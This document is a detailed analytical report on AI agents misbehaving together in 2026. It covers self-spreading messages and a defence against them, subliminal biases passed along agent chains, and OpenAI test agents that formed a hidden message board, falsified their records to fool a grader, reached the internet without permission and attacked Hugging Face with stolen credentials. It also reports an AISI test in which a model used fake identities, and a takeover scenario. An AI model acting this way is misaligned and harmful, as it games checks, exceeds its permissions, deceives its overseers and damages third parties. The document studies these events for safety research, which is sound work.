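Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped the action messages completely with a simple defence, a short paragraph in the agents' instructions that warned them about ideas that promote their own spread and told them not to comply. They then tried to evolve messages that would overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but after 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none had got past the first new agent. Some of the agents given the warning persuaded infected agents to clean up their own files.

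Other conditions also limited the spread. Agents with a task were harder to infect than idle ones, and often forgot to pass the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when the prompt said that they were on a social network. The choice of model mattered a great deal, but a more capable model was not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages even when they were in its own instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

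The threat therefore looks real but limited at present. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that an attacker usually has easier options. On a site like Moltbook, flooding the feed with automated posts reaches everyone without agents having to pass a message on. In a small coding team, one compromised agent may already give the attacker access to the whole machine.

Their search of Moltbook supports this view. They started with 1.4 million posts up to 18 March, removed a large spam campaign, and used keywords and a language model to find about 2,000 posts that seemed designed to spread themselves. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the related posts, and the activity died down when they stopped. In one campaign, seven synchronised accounts wrote most of the posts asking agents to post in a particular community and copy the request into their own posts. A few other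 agents complied, but nobody seems to have picked up the request from them. Crustafarianism, the lobster religion, lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though people who had read about it may have kept it going.

The search and the warning share a gap, because they target messages that openly include a request to copy them. Neither the idea of *isnad* on Moltbook nor the harmful constitution that Ash shared in *Agents of Chaos* included such a request, so a warning about self-spreading ideas might do little against either. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method was unlikely to produce subtle messages, and Anderson suggests that their result may partly show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise in real groups.

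### Associations that nobody can see in the text

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied whether a preference induced by subliminal prompting could pass from one agent to another. Subliminal prompting relies on odd associations that language models contain between unrelated things. For example, a model prompted to love a certain three-digit number may become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. A person reading the messages would miss this kind of influence.

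Weckbecker and colleagues first tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on the small model Qwen2.5-7B and picked the ten that most increased its preference for a given animal. They then arranged six agents in a chain, with each agent writing to the next. The first received a prompt to love one of these numbers and spread its enthusiasm, while the others had ordinary prompts. After the conversation, they asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times. They repeated the conversation 20 times for each number and discarded the fewer than 1% of conversations that mentioned the animal.

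The first agent named the lion 427 times as often as a model that had taken part in no conversation, averaged over the ten numbers. The sixth still named it 3.1 times as often. Talking about random numbers also raised the rate, so a comparison with random numbers is fairer. By that comparison, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent and 2.1-fold for the sixth. Weckbecker and colleagues tested ten animals, and by the end of the chain the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for three of them.

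These multiples make the change in the last agents look larger than it was. With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as the untouched model. The untouched model's rate must have been below 0.08%, because no rate can exceed 100%. The sixth agent named the lion 9.4 times as often as the untouched model, or in less than 1% of answers.

To test for something more harmful than a preference for certain animals, Weckbecker and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They chose ten numbers that made the model most accurate and ten that made it least accurate, and passed them along a chain of three agents.

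| Agent | Average accuracy, "truthful" numbers | Average accuracy, "deceitful" numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71.8% | 70.8% | 1.0 points |
| Second | 73.8% | 73.2% | 0.6 points |
| Third | 74.2% | 73.8% | 0.4 points |

The differences are statistically significant, but the third agent's 0.4-point difference amounts to only about three of the 684 questions. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered the score far more than the hidden association did. An open instruction to behave badly reduced the score to 63.4%. When *Thought Virus* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, its subtitle referred to "spreading subliminal biases" instead of "viral misalignment", which fits these results better.

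The study shows that, at least in two small models, a hidden preference can pass through agents that never received the original prompt. It does not show that the preference can make an agent do serious harm. The effect also faded with distance, unlike the action messages of Papadopoulos and colleagues, which agents copied word for word. Anderson still considers subliminal messages much harder to filter out, because they contain nothing suspicious.

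The cause is also hard to find in this case, because the agents must both be in contact and share a model. The link between a number and an animal differs from one model to another. If an investigator ran the same agents apart, the later ones would lose the preference, which would correctly point to contact as a cause, but the messages would show only a conversation about a number. The investigator would also have to repeat the conversation with other numbers, as Weckbecker and colleagues did, or replace some of the agents with ones that run on a different model.

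## May to July 2026: the OpenAI agents that organised and attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents separately when they found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was supposed to prevent the agents from forming a group, unlike the simulations of that spring and summer, in which researchers had grouped agents on purpose.

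Most of what is known comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI summarised its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and added a longer technical report. The other is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices with the records of about 1,300 agents. These records include the agents' written reasoning and cover a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July. There was too much text to read in six days, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several of these agents' mistakes and expect others remain.

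### The test

ExploitGym is a security test with 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough compute to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents when it had a tool for doing so, but this test provided no such tool. Each agent worked on its own isolated computer, without internet access, but all of them could install software from one shared repository.

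Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. At OpenAI, no model had found the flag for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. This percentage may be lower because agents sometimes got a flag by another route. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board, so most of the agents in the group were stuck.

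### Earlier message boards

The first known request for help dates from 12 May, when OpenAI was training an earlier research model. An agent needed a file that, according to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), staff had forgotten to upload. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the repository asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring the repository began to find such notes and add their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet.

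The board connected agents that ran on different models and had different tasks, as well as agents that never ran at the same time. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) dates the start of training for the "highly persistent" model to 11 June and points out that its agents could benefit from messages that earlier models had left.

A similar board appeared on the public internet in the same weeks. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how four researchers found thousands of messages from agents working on a web research test. The technology site tbreak reports more than 15,000 edits on one German programming wiki, with the first successful edit on 24 May. Fortune (2026) compares this board with the one in the Hugging Face incident, since agents used both to share ways of cheating on a test. *Researchers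 playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers later found more such sites. The boards therefore did not depend on something unusual about one repository.

### The outage of 4 July and the repair

OpenAI's staff had two warnings before anything broke. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository as a message board. When the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, agents already had administrator control of the repository.

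Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the repository offline. The next day, responders found that agents had taken it over. Rogero's account that OpenAI noticed the misuse only when the system crashed is therefore right about the people who led the response, but not about the whole company. OpenAI admits that those leaders did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

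OpenAI treated the problem as a break-in. It revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw that had given them control and, by 6 July, brought a rebuilt repository online. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. It restarted the tests on 7 July with the same research model, a shared repository and tasks that still included impossible ones.

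### One request for help

On 8 July an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, discovered that it could leave text in the rebuilt repository where others would see it. Over the next seven hours it concluded that the specified weakness could not give it the flag, and noticed that many other agents were using the repository. At about 23:00 UTC it posted a few abbreviated words asking for ideas.

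Other agents came across the message and began to post. One reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Growth was fast from the beginning:

| Time | Agents taking part | Posted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the request | 53 | 1,188 messages |
| 6 hours after the request | 76 | 1,953 messages |
| End of 13 July | About 1,200 | Over 70,000 messages and files |

About half of the messages shared information or ideas, and more than a quarter were questions or requests. Agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files, mostly compressed archives. Even at the end, the group was a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

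The messages were often too terse for an outsider to understand, but agents usually grasped them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this is because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

PHASEONE10841 started the main board, but if it hadn't, another agent probably would have. A different set of agents had already opened a smaller board about five hours earlier, without PHASEONE10841 knowing. PHASEONE10841 also did not realise that it had influenced the others, and believed they had discovered messaging at the same moment. Agents in the same situation thus came up with the idea of a board more than once. The main board's rapid growth, however, depended on contact between agents, since each new message made the board easier to find and more useful to join.

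### The grader that nobody had built

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the software. Any of them could have submitted a flag calculated this way and received full marks, but they did not because they believed it would count as a failure.

The belief came from the research paper on ExploitGym, which some agents had found online. According to the paper, a correct flag counts only if the agent also used the specified weakness. The agents concluded that an automated grader would read the full record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag another way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader and checked only the flag.

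This mistake determined much of what the group did. Agents that had seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to find it in their records. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on the board was devoted to three projects to deceive the imagined grader. Agents tried to swap the software they had been told to attack for an easier version, to falsify their own records, and to interfere with the grading itself. Attacking Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores, and OpenAI notes that many continued the attack although they had held the correct flag for days.

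The agents partly succeeded in falsifying records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the records of at least 96 agents, about 7% of those they studied. The ones they noticed were small and obvious tests, and they found no case of an agent removing anything from its past record. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the records it handed over. The agents said they were trying to fool the grader and hardly ever said they were trying to fool people, but investigators depend on the same records.

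The 1,200 agents did not discover the error because each agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. Agents tried to get round this by setting up automatic messages that would reach the board after a submission, but the most successful attempt showed only the beginning of the command that started the grading. The agents did correct each other on other questions. When their computers restarted without warning, for example, some agents blamed a shortage of memory. Agents that survived a restart could describe it to the rest, and the theory lost support when some reported restarts with no such shortage.

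### A coordinator and its assignments

About ten hours after the first request, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board. The new agent had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects and let it take over the research. The new agent decided it should delegate the work: "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts."

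It then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to other agents. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

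Nobody had appointed the coordinator. It seems to have held its position because of its large budget, the notes it had inherited and other agents' readiness to accept work. Many agents had started on the same projects before it arrived, and other agents gave out most of the assignments, so removing the coordinator would have disrupted the group but perhaps not ended the group's work. Wijk and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

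### Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures

As the board filled up, agents developed rules for using it. One was to set up a mailbox, where others could leave messages for a particular agent. Two agents apparently had this idea independently, and others then copied it. An agent created the first known mailbox on 9 July because the main list had become too long, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same problem and set up its own. Some hours after that, a third agent looked at another agent's mailbox, decided to adopt what it called a new convention, and made one that eventually held 124 entries.

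Agents also used words such as "hold", "veto" and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other's work. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to put it in place. The file disappeared and the owner stopped responding. A teammate with a copy checked how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place after nobody vetoed this. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

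These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. When nobody did, it went ahead. Another complained that a different agent's programs were blocking its work and that this other agent had ignored requests to pause. The agents behaved more like a large, hurried organisation without managers than like a single mind.

Impersonation became a problem on 13 July. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Within hours, agents began to add cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same author. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted signing keys and the board held 429 signed messages. The signatures only helped if agents checked them, and at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message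 without doing so.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For instance, an agent might have to disable the software it was supposed to attack, with no way to restore it. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers for these experiments, preferably agents with little budget left.

On 9 July one agent agreed to try to make its own computer restart and promised to report back. It never reported back, and its record ends just after the test. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

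Recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A reasoned that it did not want to lose its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm whether it did.

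Agents described such decisions as altruistic, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. But a poisoned agent believed it would fail anyway, so it saw little to lose. An agent that still expected to pass could be more cautious. The agent that first proposed sending messages after submission prepared to send one itself, but judged the risk to its own score too high and deleted its preparations minutes before submitting.

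### The turn to Hugging Face

The agents' search for information about the grader led to the attack on Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a dataset there with records of agents that had worked on a similar test. Access was restricted, so the agent asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials. About a day later, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that had been exposed on the internet and posted them for everyone. By then, agents had also broken into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and were using it as a base.

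For most of 10 July, only some of the group took an interest. Agents tried to open accounts or asked for access to private datasets, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots. Early on 11 July, agent 38148c found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. A second agent repeated the method and posted a version that others could use.

Many agents then abandoned their other projects, and the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues base the second figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Counting later arrivals, about 700 agents took part. These figures include agents that may have joined only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol decided what counted as taking part. Even so, there is little doubt about the scale, because about 60% of everything posted by that afternoon concerned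 Hugging Face.

At about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 became able to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. It became one of the attack's main coordinators and assigned other agents to separate parts of the work, which the agents called lanes. The earlier coordinator played a smaller role. It had sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the software in its test, and it seemed to lose interest when they found none.

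OpenAI reports that agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. People soon disagreed about why the agents had joined and how OpenAI's explanation had changed during August.

### Refusals, a veto and no alarm

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This seldom changed what they did. One agent found credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to do either, but it kept using other stolen credentials.

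Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised another agent's uploads as malicious and refused to take any part. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and mentions some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Neither investigation gives a reliable count of such agents. As in the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, the agents that refused did not stop the rest from carrying on.

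An objection had more effect when an agent asked for one. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, but worried that this might be manipulative and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact with a stranger, and the first agent obeyed. Both agents were part of a group that was breaking into other people's systems, and the email would have been sent from one of those systems. The group enforced a limit on this one tactic, but nobody enforced a limit on the attack as a whole.

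One agent could also lead another to set aside its doubts. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything.

No agent alerted a human. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the records, and it found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a human because no user was present, but they did not look for a way. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

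### How the attack wound down

The attack ended because agents stopped running, not because they decided to abandon it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an external process probably shut the agents down, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many budgets would run out together.

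Traffic on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents could still do serious damage. According to OpenAI's chronology, they collected more credentials during 12 July and downloaded Hugging Face's private code early on 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out later that day. Some agents assumed the errors were a temporary fault and waited. One posted on the board that its stolen credential no longer worked.

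Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI had asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the attackers.

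## August 2026: competing explanations of the Hugging Face attack

The public account of the Hugging Face attack changed three times in six weeks. On 16 July Hugging Face blamed an unknown intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents and assumes that an attacker was running them on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and the next day announced that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stressed how capable such models are once developers remove their safeguards.

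Cotra began investigating at the end of July, assuming that the agents wanted the answers to their test and that either a few had escaped separately or one had started several helpers. OpenAI revealed the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, Wijk and colleagues reported that there were about 700 attackers, most of them mainly looking for information about a grader.

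Once OpenAI had identified the agents, a human attacker was no longer a plausible explanation. Impossible tasks, habits learned in training and missing safeguards could have affected all the agents even without contact between them, whereas peer influence required contact. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from peers.

### Impossible tasks

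The 198 tasks that no model had solved, out of 898, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The other 700 made up 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks gives

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as one that some model had solved. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most 213 tasks (198 ÷ 0.93), including no more than 15 of the 700 solved ones.

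This is strong evidence that being stuck drove agents to the board, but it does not measure how the board affected their behaviour. Agents with impossible tasks might all have attacked an outside company on their own, with the board only giving them somewhere to meet. Or they might all have given up quietly if discussion on the board had not persuaded them to attack. In either case, unsolved tasks would dominate the board and the ratio could be 47. To measure the board's effect, an investigator would have to compare agents with the same task, some with access to a board and some without.

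Part of the ratio may also come from differences in how long agents run. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to find the board and post there.

An impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent join. Only about 1,200 agents in total used the board, but about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks.

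Two cases from training show what a stuck agent might do alone. On 8 May an agent needed online files it could not reach to complete a spreadsheet. It tried and failed to get onto the internet through the shared software repository. On 13 May, two months before the attack, another agent had internet access but could not find a file it needed. It used a stranger's login credential, which had been exposed online, to look for the file on Hugging Face. OpenAI mentions no help from other agents in either case.

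### Persistence and longer runs

OpenAI found that agents running on the research model, which it had trained to be persistent, rarely gave up on a task. The longer they worked, the more often they used forbidden methods. OpenAI also reported that agents with a higher reasoning effort, meaning a larger allowance of text for thinking, could be more likely to use the message board.

OpenAI set these allowances, so the comparison is more informative than if agents had chosen how long to work. But a larger allowance also gives an agent more time to come across the board. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in any hour, it has about a 5% chance over 5 hours and a 39% chance over 50, even if it is no more inclined to cheat. OpenAI would need to compare rates per hour of work to separate the effect of persistence from that of opportunity.

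Comparing the two models involved gives a rough idea of how much the model mattered. Wijk and colleagues received 1,196 records found by searching for use of the main board. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of these (about 10%) but made up only about 5% of the attackers. If both figures are right, about 29% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 62% of those running on the research model. The research model may have been more willing to attack, but its agents may also have had larger budgets or been running at different times.

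A third OpenAI model also showed this behaviour. On 19 July, agents running on it found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used that material to regain administrator control. The model was related to OpenAI's next release, Astra, but the final stages of its training were different.

### What training rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning recorded in millions of past runs for similar behaviour. It found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. That agent took control of part of the system to change the time, and was also rewarded.

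OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. Agents also probed systems outside their task increasingly often over part of one of these runs. This is consistent with the model learning that such methods earn rewards. But a model also becomes more capable during training, so it may have cheated more partly because it got better at finding ways to cheat. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without these rewards. Such cheating is hard to train away because developers often want an agent to find shortcuts.

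The habit of working together may also have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to divide a job among subagents, which are helper agents that communicate through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without this tool left notes in shared systems, and other agents found them and replied. Training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the models generalised from using the official tool to using any channel they could find.

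OpenAI's figures support this only in part. During one of the training runs for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. That run seems to have changed what agents shared more than how often they communicated. The tendency to communicate without authorisation could have formed earlier.

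Training with subagents could explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. Anderson would be more worried if the agents had instead learned from training on other tasks that recruiting others is generally useful, because developers could then expect the same habit in models that had never worked with subagents. Neither kind of training would explain why agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

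Accounts also differ on how the habit survived OpenAI's repair of the repository in early July. The cybersecurity news site WeLiveSecurity reports that when the tests resumed, agents used notes left by their predecessors. But OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the rebuild had erased every message. The research model had been in training while an earlier board existed, so its agents could have learned to look for such boards even if none of the old notes survived. If so, the July agents' behaviour would have a common cause in their training, which would itself have been shaped partly by contact between the agents of May and June.

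### Missing safeguards

OpenAI had run ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. After the attack, it built a test of how often a model working on the same kind of problem breaks into systems outside its task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the harness and standing instructions that customers get than with the sparser instructions that OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI describes the customer harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

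This result is closer to an experiment than OpenAI's evidence about training, because OpenAI changed a suspected cause and measured the effect. It suggests that better instructions and limits can prevent most such behaviour even when some tasks are impossible. But the result is preliminary, and because the harness and instructions changed together, it is unclear which mattered more. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and it had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. OpenAI also does not say whether the agents in the new test could find a message board.

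A 100-fold reduction might not have been enough to prevent an attack by so many agents. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 agents (5%) would break into systems outside their task. After the reduction, 10 still would, and any of them could post a working method for the rest to copy. Tests of single agents cannot show whether the others would copy it under better instructions.

OpenAI also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the attack. An automatic reviewer used in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it was given. According to OpenAI, a newer system that reads agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for when it ran these tests. The tests address how people could have stopped the attack, not why the agents started it. The missing safeguards cannot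 explain why only some agents joined, because the agents that never joined lacked them too.

### Why the attackers joined

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of 100 agents that joined between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. The model labelled every motive an agent expressed, so one agent could have several labels.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
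| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60% of these agents acted mainly to learn about the grader, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or records. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The two accounts differ partly in interpretation, because a record of another agent's attempt could contain an answer and also show how a grader had treated the attempt. Many agents had no clear plan and were looking for anything useful.

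Peer influence may have been a stronger motive than the agents' statements suggest. Between 25 and 46 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a wish to help others, depending on how many mentioned both, but an agent can follow others without saying so. The agents' interest in the grader was also based on a mistaken belief that had spread on the board.

One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". An impossible task could have led the agent to do this even if it had been working alone, whereas the influence of its peers required contact with them. The quote doesn't show whether either reason would have been enough on its own.

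Participation among the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues followed rose from about 20% to over 90% once a working method was on the board. This is the strongest evidence that contact between agents had an effect, because hundreds of agents are very unlikely to have discovered the same method independently within hours.

However, the agents received a working method at almost the same time as they learned that their peers were using it. Many may have already wanted to get into Hugging Face but not known how. Others may have joined because their peers had, as in the conformity experiments of that spring. An investigator could separate these effects by giving one set of agents the method without telling them that others were using it, and telling another set about the attack without giving them the method.

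### Whether the board made agents worse

Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents there were not a random sample. They may have been easier to persuade, because the group gave them a justification for what they were already doing. This could also help explain why none of them reported the group to a person.

Comparing agents on the board with agents that never found it would therefore exaggerate the board's influence. Suppose 80% of the agents on the board misbehaved, compared with 10% of the rest. If 70% of those on the board would have misbehaved anyway, the board accounts for only 10 of the 70 percentage points between the two groups. The comparison of the 533 agents avoids part of this problem because it follows the same agents before and after the method appeared. But it applies only to agents that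 were already on the board, and cannot show how an agent with no interest in cheating would have reacted.

Anderson describes two ways in which the group could have made matters worse. Contact with other agents may have made each agent behave worse than it would have alone. Or the group as a whole may have been less aligned than its members, even if no member changed. For example, one agent might find a stolen credential but not use it, while a second knows how to use such credentials but has none. If the first posts the credential, the two together can carry out a break-in neither would have managed alone.

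The incident provides evidence for both explanations. One agent stopped because of its doubts and resumed because another agent posted "GO". The attack also relied on credentials, methods and tools that different agents had contributed. Anderson thinks some agents might have failed without this help, though he cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as agents working separately that processed the same amount of text. He still expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where many agents can act before defenders respond and combine weaknesses found in different places.

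### The same behaviour in another company's model

A security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, suggests that other companies' models also behave this way, which would mean that OpenAI's training is not the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes how agents acted against real people and organisations during the test. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters.

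The test ran from 25 to 28 July and consisted of 122 attempts at two challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of these attempts. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI as counting 19 such actions in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These totals do not show how likely each model is to misbehave, because they are not rates and one attempt could include several actions.

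In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer noticed and refused. AISI knew of no actual harm. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model realised that it was dealing with real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe and saw signs of deception.

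According to Anderson, instances of Mythos 5 also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate attempts and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers this less serious than what OpenAI's agents did. Still, it suggests that agents can improvise coordination without OpenAI's particular training or shared repository.

The two incidents have several possible causes in common. In both, agents faced security challenges with some safeguards off. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models to work with subagents, but this is unconfirmed. If so, both companies' agents may have learned to coordinate in the same way. Otherwise, coordination must be able to develop without that training. In either case, the explanation has to cover more than one company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta had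 both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### What the investigators could not check

Nobody has rerun the OpenAI agents in isolation. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it says it withdrew access even from its own researchers. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not question the model or test how it behaved with and without a message board.

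Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The evidence about rewards, subagents and safeguards therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the attack as an unlikely accident. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, but several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

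The independent findings also changed as more data arrived. Wijk and colleagues first received records from about 80 agents, then about 285, and finally about 1,300. OpenAI estimated that the set of 285 covered about 30% of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues discovered that agents had falsified parts of their records when they examined the largest set. They had not found this in an earlier search for deception.

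Using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models, to read the records caused further problems. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another Sol agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

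Wijk and colleagues found no specific sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They worried that reading about agents colluding might make Sol more likely to collude. These doubts most affect the table of motives, because Sol assigned the labels and the investigators had no time to check them closely. The basic facts of the attack are more certain, because Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records support them.

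The investigators also disclosed pressures on their own judgement. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. OpenAI could remove confidential information and limited them to thirty direct excerpts from agents' reasoning. They still stand by their conclusions.

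### A warning about AI or a failure of supervision

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, considers the attack a major warning. She places it more than halfway between the reward hacking known six months earlier and a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent changing a test or reading an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents pursued shared projects, continued the work of agents that had stopped, and tried to falsify records.

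Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. She fears such a group could disable the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer, more capable models. If the company and then governments came to depend on those models, the group might eventually gain real power. She notes that the July agents made little effort to deceive people, but thinks they could easily have deceived them if their target had been people instead of a grader.

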